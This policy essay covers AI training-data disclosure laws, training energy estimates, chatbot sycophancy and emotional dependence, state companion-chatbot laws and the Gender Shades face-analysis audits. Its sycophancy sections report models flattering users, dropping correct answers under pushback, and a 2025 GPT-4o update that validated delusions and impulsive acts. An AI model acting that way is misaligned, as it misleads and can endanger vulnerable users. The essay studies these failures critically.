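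California's training-data law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to disclose information about their training data on 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law contains no penalty of its own. To enforce it, the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition.

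OpenAI and Anthropic both published summaries. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), both disclose that the companies' data may include personal information, and both discuss licensing only in general terms. Goodwin attributes the general wording on licensing to the difficulty of verifying who holds the rights to third-party data. OpenAI's summary groups its sources into broad classes such as public material, data from partners and information from users. *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, a blog post, complains that Anthropic's summary mostly repeats facts already widely known about the industry. That is a fair complaint about usefulness, but the words "high-level" may require only a broad summary.

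Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets. It says even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to reveal. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty remained in force.

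A group of AI researchers told the court that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and test questions that the model has already seen, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). A summary as broad as the first ones can conceal the same things. This leaves the law's supporters with an awkward choice, because interpreting it strictly enough to expose such material strengthens xAI's claim about trade secrets, while accepting vague summaries makes the law easier to defend but less useful.

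### A limit on collection became a summary afterwards

Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much data as the documentation budget could cover. This was stricter than either law because it would have limited the size of datasets, while the laws let a company collect everything it can find and describe it later.

| | Bender and colleagues' proposal | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
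|---|---|---|---|
| When the work happens | Before and during collection | By the time the model goes on the market | Before release or a substantial update |
| Level of detail | Thorough | Largest datasets and web domains | Summary of all the datasets |
| If a developer can't document some data | Don't collect it | Describe it in broad terms | Describe it in broad terms |

Taken literally, the proposal would have ruled out current models. If a person needs one minute to document a web page, the 360 million pages in C4 would take six million hours, or 3,000 years of full-time work. Meta trained Scout on more than 200 times as much text. Legislators who want their voters to have useful chatbots were unlikely to adopt such a rule.

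A milder version was feasible, though. A crawler can record each page's address, date, language and any licence it finds, and a person can then write a datasheet for each source. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes the Olmo models, goes further by publishing its training data, so other people can examine the text instead of relying on the institute's description. Companies that train on licensed or private text can't simply do the same.

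AB 412, another Californian bill, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often does not exist and that developers cannot realistically obtain it. The objection is partly about copyright, which in the United States protects a work without registration, so no complete list of owners exists. But where a company did not record which pages it copied, the problem is the documentation debt that Bender and colleagues warned about, since records are hard to produce later if nobody made them at the time. Excusing developers on that ground would reward them for not keeping records.

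### Estimating the energy used in training

Energy is easier to summarise in one number, and an outsider can estimate it from a few facts:

energy = accelerators × hours × power per accelerator × overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the grid

Accelerators are the specialised chips that do most of the calculation. Overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by its computers' use. Cooling accounts for much of the difference between the two. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

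If 1,000 accelerators each draw 0.7 kilowatts for 30 days, with an overhead factor of 1.1, they run for 720,000 accelerator-hours and use about 554,000 kWh (720,000 × 0.7 × 1.1). The run emits about 222 tonnes on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh, which is typical of grids that burn a lot of gas and coal. It emits about 28 tonnes at 0.05 kg per kWh, which is possible with mostly nuclear or hydroelectric power.

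Real disclosures show the same sensitivity to location. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, reported that training its model used 570,000 to 760,000 kWh and emitted 2 to 300 tonnes. The upper energy figure is only a third higher than the lower one, so nearly all the uncertainty about emissions comes from the electricity supply.

The formula leaves out failed experiments, chip manufacturing and the energy used to answer people's questions after release. A chip's rated power is a maximum, so using it tends to overstate what the chip draws.

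### An estimate 88 times too high

The best-known early estimate went wrong because outsiders lacked the right inputs. The 284 tonnes that Bender and colleagues cited came from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, in which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the emissions of Google's automated search for a better translation model. Google had published the number of training steps but not the energy, so Strubell and colleagues worked out how long the steps would take on a machine with eight ordinary graphics chips:

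274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 overhead × 0.433 kg per kWh ≈ 284 tonnes

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, put the search's true emissions at 3.2 tonnes. Strubell and colleagues' estimate was too high by a factor of nearly five because Google had used its own more efficient chips in a data centre with low overhead. It was too high by a further factor of about 19 because they had assumed that Google ran the search on the full-sized model, when it had used a small version.

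Patterson's team later calculated that training the model the search had found emitted about 2.4 kg of CO2 equivalent, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 284 tonnes that many readers had attributed to it.

The arithmetic in the 2019 paper was correct, but its inputs were wrong, and readers had no way to discover this. Only Google had the right inputs, and it took almost two years to publish them. Some of the people who helped write the correction had designed the search, so they were well informed but also had a stake in the answer. A disclosure duty should therefore cover the inputs (the chips, hours, overhead and location) as well as the total. Outsiders could then check a company's figure instead of relying on a critic's guess or the company's word.

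### Company figures and the EU's energy duties

Meta's card for Llama 4 passes a simple check of this kind. Multiplying 7.38 million chip-hours by 0.7 kW gives about 5.2 million kWh. The card reports 1,999 tonnes of emissions, which implies 0.39 kg per kWh, a plausible average for American electricity. That is the "location-based" total. The card also reports a "market-based" total of zero, because Meta matches its electricity use with purchases of clean power. A law that requires companies to report emissions without specifying the method would let them report either total.

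Meta is an exception among large developers. Wan and colleagues found that ten of the 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed no key environmental information. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, reported how much energy and water they used in training. AI21 Labs had stopped publishing the figures it gave in 2024.

Some companies disclose the footprint of a single answer instead. In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours and emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. A month earlier, the French company Mistral reported that a 400-token answer from one of its models emitted 1.14 grams, or 38 times as much. The comparison is unfair to Mistral because Google's figure accounts for its clean electricity purchases and the answers may differ in length.

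We also can't calculate Google's total from a median. If three prompts use 0.2, 0.2 and 5 watt-hours, the median is 0.2 but the average is 1.8. A few long tasks could therefore use most of the electricity without affecting the published figure. Wan and colleagues similarly point out that no one can calculate the total impact from a per-answer figure when companies don't disclose how many answers they give.

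The AI Act could fill part of this gap. Providers of general-purpose models must record the energy used in training, or estimate it from the computation if they don't know it. The code's form has fields for the amount in megawatt-hours and the method of calculation. But this information is in the private file, so customers can't use it to compare models. Providers also don't have to record the energy a model uses once it is in service, because the form covers only the computation needed for a benchmark task.

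A separate EU law, the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. The 1,000 accelerators in the example draw 700 kW, so an EU data centre that held them would have to report. But the report would not break down energy use by model, and the directive does not apply to data centres outside the EU, where many of the largest models are trained.

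### Who can take credit

Hugging Face's guidance cites the 2019 model-card paper, and Meta, Google and other developers call their own model documentation "model cards". Mitchell later joined Hugging Face, which probably added to the paper's influence.

Research on documentation also had a recorded influence on AB 2013. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the *CLeAR Documentation Framework*, a 2024 guide from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, on why documentation matters. Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who both co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, helped write the guide. The committee did not cite *Stochastic Parrots* itself, so that paper's influence on the law is plausible but undocumented.

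The evidence that academics influenced the EU's summary requirement is weaker. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) attributes both the European and Californian duties partly to academics who campaigned for "nutrition facts for AI", and Wan and colleagues write that the AI Act incorporated their index. In both cases, researchers are describing the influence of researchers. Publishers and artists also lobbied for the summary, for their own reasons. I would rate the academic influence as plausible.

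The 2019 energy estimate had a documented influence on Google, where Patterson and colleagues wrote partly to correct it. Its influence on the AI Act's energy rules is only plausible. Efficiency gains since then look mostly independent of the estimate, because they also save developers money.

### Whether disclosure has reduced the harm

The clearest success in exposing a problem with training data came from full access. LAION-5B was a public index of billions of images on the web, which companies used to train image generators. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the index in 2023 and found 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION, the organisation behind the index, withdrew it and released a cleaned version the next year. An accurate summary, such as "images from the public web",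 would not have revealed the suspected material. Full access also carried a risk, since anyone could have used the same index to find the images.

The new summaries have no comparable result so far. They might help a rights holder decide whether to sue, or a regulator decide which company to investigate. Neither use would show up in the Transparency Index, which records only what companies disclose. Counting the complaints, lawsuits and purchasing decisions that rely on a summary would be a better test.

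Published energy figures have at least shown how large a saving is possible. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The makers of BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, reported 433 megawatt-hours and 25 tonnes. BLOOM used about a third of the energy, but its emissions were less than a twentieth of GPT-3's, mainly because its makers trained it in France, where most electricity is nuclear. They chose a French public supercomputer because the government offered it to them, so disclosure did not cause this saving.

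Total energy use has kept rising. Google reported that its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, though it also reported lower emissions from powering them. A duty to publish energy use might still lead large customers to prefer efficient models, but they would need comparable figures for each model. The EU currently collects those figures but keeps them confidential.

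## Flattery and emotional dependence: from research finding to release tests and chatbot laws

Developers can meter the energy use of a training run, but they have no such direct measure of whether a chatbot flatters its users or makes them dependent on it. Users who enjoy the flattery may also give it good ratings. Researchers had described both problems by 2023, but OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, had no release test for either when an update went badly wrong in April 2025. OpenAI has since added tests for emotional dependence, and some American states have passed laws on companion chatbots.

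### What researchers expected in 2021

In a 2021 taxonomy, Weidinger and colleagues imagined an anxious user who asks a chatbot for therapy or friendship, and a chatbot that replies that it is a fully qualified therapist. They expected people to believe that humanlike systems had empathy and sound reasoning, and to rely on them where a mistake could do harm. But they noted that little research existed on how people behave with powerful chatbots.

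They also cited evidence that people respond socially to a humanlike chatbot even when they know it is a machine. If so, a notice that says "you are talking to an AI" may correct a false belief without weakening an attachment. Another worry was that developers would tune chatbots for the same measures as video recommendations, which would encourage overuse.

Confiding in a chatbot can also help. Alison Darcy, who founded the mental health company Woebot, says that stigma is often the main reason people don't talk to somebody, and that a chatbot removes it. A remedy that makes chatbots colder, or keeps people away from them, could leave some users with nobody to confide in.

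### How ratings can reward flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Developers can unintentionally encourage it in post-training. Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A preference model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the preference model scores highly. If raters slightly favor answers that agree with the user, the chatbot will learn to agree more.

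Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether raters favour answers that agree with the user, using 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters chose, though no single feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

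Training can magnify a small bias. If raters choose the agreeable answer 56% of the time, its advantage on a preference model's scale is 0.24, the natural logarithm of 56/44. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. At the best balance between score and penalty:

odds of an agreeable answer after training = odds before training × e^(advantage ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds of the agreeable answer rise about 11-fold, so a chatbot that gave it 10% of the time would give it 55% of the time. This assumes the answers differ in no other way. Real preference models also reward truthful answers, which often works against flattery.

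The early experiments showed that sycophancy was common. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user, followed by a question about politics, philosophy or language research. The models tended to choose the answer that suited the biography, and larger models did so more. Sharma and colleagues then tried more ordinary tasks on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta:

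- The assistants commented more favourably on an argument, a poem or a piece of mathematics if the user claimed to like it.
- When the researchers questioned correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- A wrong answer that the user suggested tentatively reduced accuracy by up to 27%.
- If the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

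The team also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs, so they were probably missing falsehoods rather than rewarding flattery.

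### Causes other than ratings

Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy in a model that had not yet been trained against the preference model, but many later papers still blamed ratings for it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested three small open models after each stage of training. On a test of social flattery, the models' average score rose from 47% after pretraining to 78% after they had learned from example answers, and it was still 78% at the end of training. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of test and model, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

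The pattern varied across tests. The pretrained models were the most likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, and later training reduced this. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and the study did not cover ratings from a live product with millions of users. The study shows that cleaning up the ratings may not be enough, because a model can learn flattery from the example answers it is trained on.

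In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) distinguished appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should correct or qualify. Raters in three datasets preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, but they varied with who was rating. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points on a public site where users compare chatbots and −2.3 points in a dataset from annotators in five countries.

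Personal information had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A developer who reduced flattery by fixing the training data could therefore bring some of it back by adding a memory feature.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone and were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

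A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins if only the primary signal counts, but the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68 if user ratings get 40% of the weight. The flattering answer wins whenever ratings have more than a third of the weight.

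The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the update with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", and several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against its users' approval and decided to launch the update.

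The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. The update flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites one user who reported telling ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and could hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly replied that it was proud of them. Another user said that after an hour's conversation ChatGPT insisted they were a messenger from God.

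By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The A/B test had missed the problem because, like the new reward signal, it measured whether people liked the answers.

### Why a published finding was not yet a release test

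Sharma and colleagues had published their test questions 18 months before the update, and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4 was one of the five assistants they tested. OpenAI had already instructed its models, in its rules for them, not to be sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and that it had researchers working on emotional reliance. Their work had not become part of the release process, and the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

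The public tests would have cost little to run, but they might not have caught the worst answers. They mostly use factual questions, essays and poems, whereas the update's most dangerous replies went to people who were deluded or distressed. *SyPS* (2026) later found that tests that use only one neutral wording may underestimate the risk, since real users often sound confident or upset, or ask for approval.

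Research on sycophancy had already been published, but OpenAI promised to add tests for it only after a public failure and rollback. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", and planned to give more weight to testers' impressions. In July the Georgetown brief noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

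### Measuring distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI next turned to users in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good and bad answers, retrain its model and measure the result. The table shows the main figures.

| | Emotional reliance | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm |
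|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in bad answers in real use | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians on hard cases | 42% | 39% | 52% |
| Score on an automated test, before and after | 50% → 97% | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% |

These small percentages represent many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect, so a small change in method can change the estimates considerably.

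The automated scores are the least reliable part of the table. They imply that bad answers about emotional reliance fell by about 95%, while clinicians found a fall of 42%. The two comparisons used different conversations and different older models, so they can't be compared directly, but the clinicians' figure is a good reason not to read 97% as the share of users who got a safe answer. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. All the figures measure what ChatGPT wrote, not whether users felt better, saw more of their friends or stayed alive.

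In 2025 OpenAI admitted that its safeguards became less reliable as a conversation went on, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. The company reported 39% better performance on suicide and self-harm cases that developed over several conversations, again in its own tests. It also added parental controls and a feature that lets adults name a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify if it detects a serious risk of self-harm.

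### A failed test that did not stop a release

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health to its standard release tests in late 2025. The following August, it published results for a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-5.6* (2026). In the tests, simulated users kept steering long conversations towards trouble, and OpenAI measured the share of the model's messages that complied with its policies. On self-harm, that share fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for the new version, so the violation rate tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%.

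OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported that live experiments had shown no increase in bad answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and said it would keep monitoring. The decision is hard to reconcile with its 2025 promise to block releases based on indirect measures even when live results look good.

The decision was still more defensible than the one in April 2025. This time the live experiments tested for bad answers as well as user satisfaction. The simulated test was designed to be difficult and left out safeguards that protect users of the real product. But an experiment with 100,000 users would include only about 150 people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, so only a very large live test would reveal a change in how the model answers them.

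The report on GPT-5.6 has sections on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, but none on sycophancy, so an outsider can't tell from it whether OpenAI tested for the problem that caused the 2025 rollback. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the newer model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six tests for users under 18, including one on emotional reliance.

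Outside tests are less reassuring. In May 2026 Axios reported on tests that clinicians designed for the Seattle firm Mpathic. The leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers when a user mentioned suicide openly, but still struggled when the signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 14-model comparison likewise suggests that inappropriate agreement was still common across the industry in 2026, although Meta sells a rival assistant.

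Flattery and dependence also seem connected. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which sycophantic chatbots made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the chatbot. But developers can't simply remove everything that makes a chatbot pleasant. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports studies in which 877 people read conversations and rated the chatbot. Those who found a chatbot more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathetic.

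### The Raine lawsuit and California's first law

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months, advised him on how to proceed and offered to help him write a note, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the case concerns the earlier version of GPT-4o. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

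More families sued, and by February 2026 a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases against OpenAI into one California proceeding. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant facts. In October 2026 eight states also sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, which probably includes some general-purpose assistants. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. For users they know are minors, operators must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

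These duties would have been easy for a large company to meet, because an operator owed no special protection to a user whose age it did not know. The law also did not require chatbots to be tested for flattery or dependence before release.

### Twelve state laws and two stricter ones

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to take effect in 2027.

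Two stricter laws followed. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes the New York law's main provisions.

| | The twelve laws | California's SB 1119 | New York's October law |
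|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Also publish a child safety policy | With a child, the chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person or has emotions |
| Crisis protocol | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help | If a child is in imminent danger, alert a linked parent or offer a direct way to reach a crisis line | New York's earlier law already requires one |
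| Age | Ten give minors extra protection, mostly if the provider knows or should know their age | Determine every user's age, or protect all users as minors | Applies to users under 18 |
| Risk assessment and design | Usually "reasonable measures" against sexual content and manipulation of minors | Written risk assessment before release, and independent audits | Bans a dozen "unsafe" features, including flattery |

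The disclosure duty is the most widespread, but it may do the least to reduce dependence. If Weidinger and colleagues were right that people respond socially even to chatbots they know are machines, a notice will mainly help the few who mistake the chatbot for a person. New York's approach addresses the cause more directly because it restricts what the chatbot may claim about its feelings and its relationship with the child.

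The crisis protocols vary in quality. Oregon's law is the only one that refers to clinical best practice, and Hawaii's requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. Elsewhere, an operator might comply by showing a helpline number when a user mentions suicide. Mpathic's results suggest that the leading chatbots already handle explicit mentions of suicide fairly well and need to improve on subtler ones.

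California's risk assessment is the closest of these rules to a release test. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot that children may use, the operator must assess whether it could cause them physical, financial or severe psychological harm, invade their privacy or discriminate against them. The operator must also describe its measures against those risks. If the rule had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to assess the risk of psychological harm in writing before launch, and an auditor could have asked why there was no test for sycophancy.

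Connecticut's law may have a similar effect in a different way. It forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A careful company would have to check for those interactions before offering the chatbot to minors. Almost any language model can produce almost any sentence with enough prompting, so the law's reach depends largely on how courts interpret "capable".

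### Privacy, age checks and conflicting rules

Critics object most strongly to the age checks. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that checking everyone's age inconveniences adults and forces companies to collect more personal data. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. The report instead proposes an optional "child flag" that parents would set once on a device and that apps would have to check for.

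Another drawback is that age estimates are sometimes wrong. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 million of whom are minors, and its age estimates are right 95% of the time for both groups. It would miss 500,000 minors and wrongly treat 4.5 million adults as minors. Almost a third of the people it labelled as minors would be adults, and many would have to show identification to remove the label.

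SB 1119 partly answers these objections. For apps, it relies mainly on an age signal that the operating system and app store pass on, which is similar to Ambrose's flag but mandatory. The signal gives only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. For websites, California's draft rules would accept cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. An operator can also avoid age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children. But the draft rules also accept facial analysis and government identification, which many companies may find simpler.

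An operator can avoid most of SB 1119's requirements by excluding minors. Some children would then lose a tool that helps them with homework or loneliness, and others would move to a less careful service.

The number of state rules is a more practical problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and calls the rules "increasingly fragmented". A company can often handle the differences by following the strictest rule everywhere. Eichen and Leong expect that largely the same age-estimation methods will satisfy both California and Colorado.

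That approach fails when two protections conflict. SB 1119 requires operators to switch off persistent memory for children by default, which fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that user profiles increase inappropriate agreement. But Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and an operator that keeps no record between conversations may not notice the repetition. Regulators could resolve this by treating narrow safety notes, like OpenAI's summaries, separately from memory that personalises the chatbot.

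The flattery that New York bans is hard to define. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are vague, which leaves companies unsure where ordinary responsiveness ends. Ambrose goes further and advises legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy" at all. Telling a child that a good essay is good does no harm, and a company that fears a lawsuit might train its chatbot to withhold deserved praise.

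Research offers regulators a better standard than the word "flattery". Bhattacharjee and colleagues check whether the user's claim is valid before they judge the response, and their automated grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples. A regulator could prohibit endorsing a child's false or dangerous belief and use such a grader to find cases for people to review, but an 8% error rate would be too high for automatic penalties.

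### Whether the duties reduce harm

Most of the laws are too new to judge by their results. OpenAI made its largest reported improvements in October 2025, before SB 243 took effect, so compliance with a law already in force can't explain them, though the company may have acted partly because it expected regulation. Its figures also describe the model's answers, not users' wellbeing, so they would be weak evidence of reduced harm even if a law had caused the improvement.

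Researchers could learn more from the nine laws that start in 2027 by comparing young people's chatbot use and mental health in states with and without these laws, before and after the rules begin. The comparison will be less informative if companies change their chatbots nationwide, because children in the other states will get the same protection.

SB 243, as passed in 2025, also requires operators to report annually, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. A higher number could mean that chatbots are recognising danger more often or that more users are in danger. Regulators would learn more from follow-up surveys on whether users contacted the service and whether it helped.

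### What drove the changes

Users' complaints had a documented influence on the rollback. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it watched that weekend, and it attributes its new release rules to the failed launch. It does not credit Sharma and colleagues' paper, so the paper's influence on OpenAI's tests and on its existing rule against sycophancy is plausible but undocumented. The Georgetown brief did use the 2023 findings to explain the problem to policymakers, and it pointed them to the public test sets. It is unclear whether those findings led New York to ban flattery.

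Deaths had a stronger influence on the laws. State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, before the GPT-4o update and the Raine lawsuit. He campaigned for it with Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot from another company, Character.AI. The influence of Setzer's death on the bill is documented. SB 1119's name, "Adam's Law," appears to refer to Adam Raine. If so, it is evidence that his death influenced that bill.

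The lawsuits' effect is harder to isolate because they also made the deaths widely known. On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI published a post about its safeguards for people in crisis, and it introduced parental controls the next month. The timing makes the suit's influence plausible. Some of the work was probably independent of the suit, since OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that it had been working with mental health and safety experts for more than two years.

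Press coverage has one documented effect, on the Georgetown brief, which says that a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill prompted it. Coverage plausibly influenced the statutes too, though legislators also had political reasons to act. Hochul signed New York's law less than a week before an election in which she was running.

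## What makes developers and governments act on a critique

Sharma and colleagues published their findings on flattery 18 months before OpenAI's failed GPT-4o update, but OpenAI promised tests before release only after it rolled the update back. Nobody can tell from one company and one event how much the research contributed. A better test compares companies that a critique named with similar companies it left out, and the clearest such comparison concerns facial-analysis software.

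### Named and unnamed companies

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++), that classify people in photos as men or women. Existing test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned people, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

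The companies received the results in December 2017, two months before the study named them in public and the *New York Times* covered it. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added programs from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
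|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. At the 2018 error rates, Amazon's program would misclassify about 85 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the collection, and Microsoft's would misclassify about four.

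IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, so its influence on them is documented. Its influence on Megvii is plausible. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because nobody ran the test on their programs in 2017, and they may have improved just as much from a worse start. Their overall error rates in 2018, 8.7% and 6.6%, were close to those of the named companies the year before. This fits the idea that being named prompted the improvement but doesn't prove it.

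The second test also showed that a claim by IBM was misleading. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. If outsiders had not repeated the test, customers would have had only IBM's figure.

### Why chatbots are a harder case

Each photo in *Gender Shades* had one answer that the testers treated as correct, so a company could not easily dispute its score. A question to a chatbot about religion or grief has no such answer, and automatic toxicity scorers make enough mistakes that a developer could reasonably doubt their results. A chatbot's answers also vary between attempts and depend on what the user said earlier.

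The companies also had a commercial reason to fix their face software. The software's overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and customers pay for accuracy. Deduplication spread among language-model developers for a similar reason. Developers gain much less from documenting their training data in detail, and the documentation can help people who want to sue them. Most large developers still disclose little. *Gender Shades* is therefore good evidence that publicity can speed up a fix a company would want anyway, but weaker evidence that it can force a fix that costs the company money.

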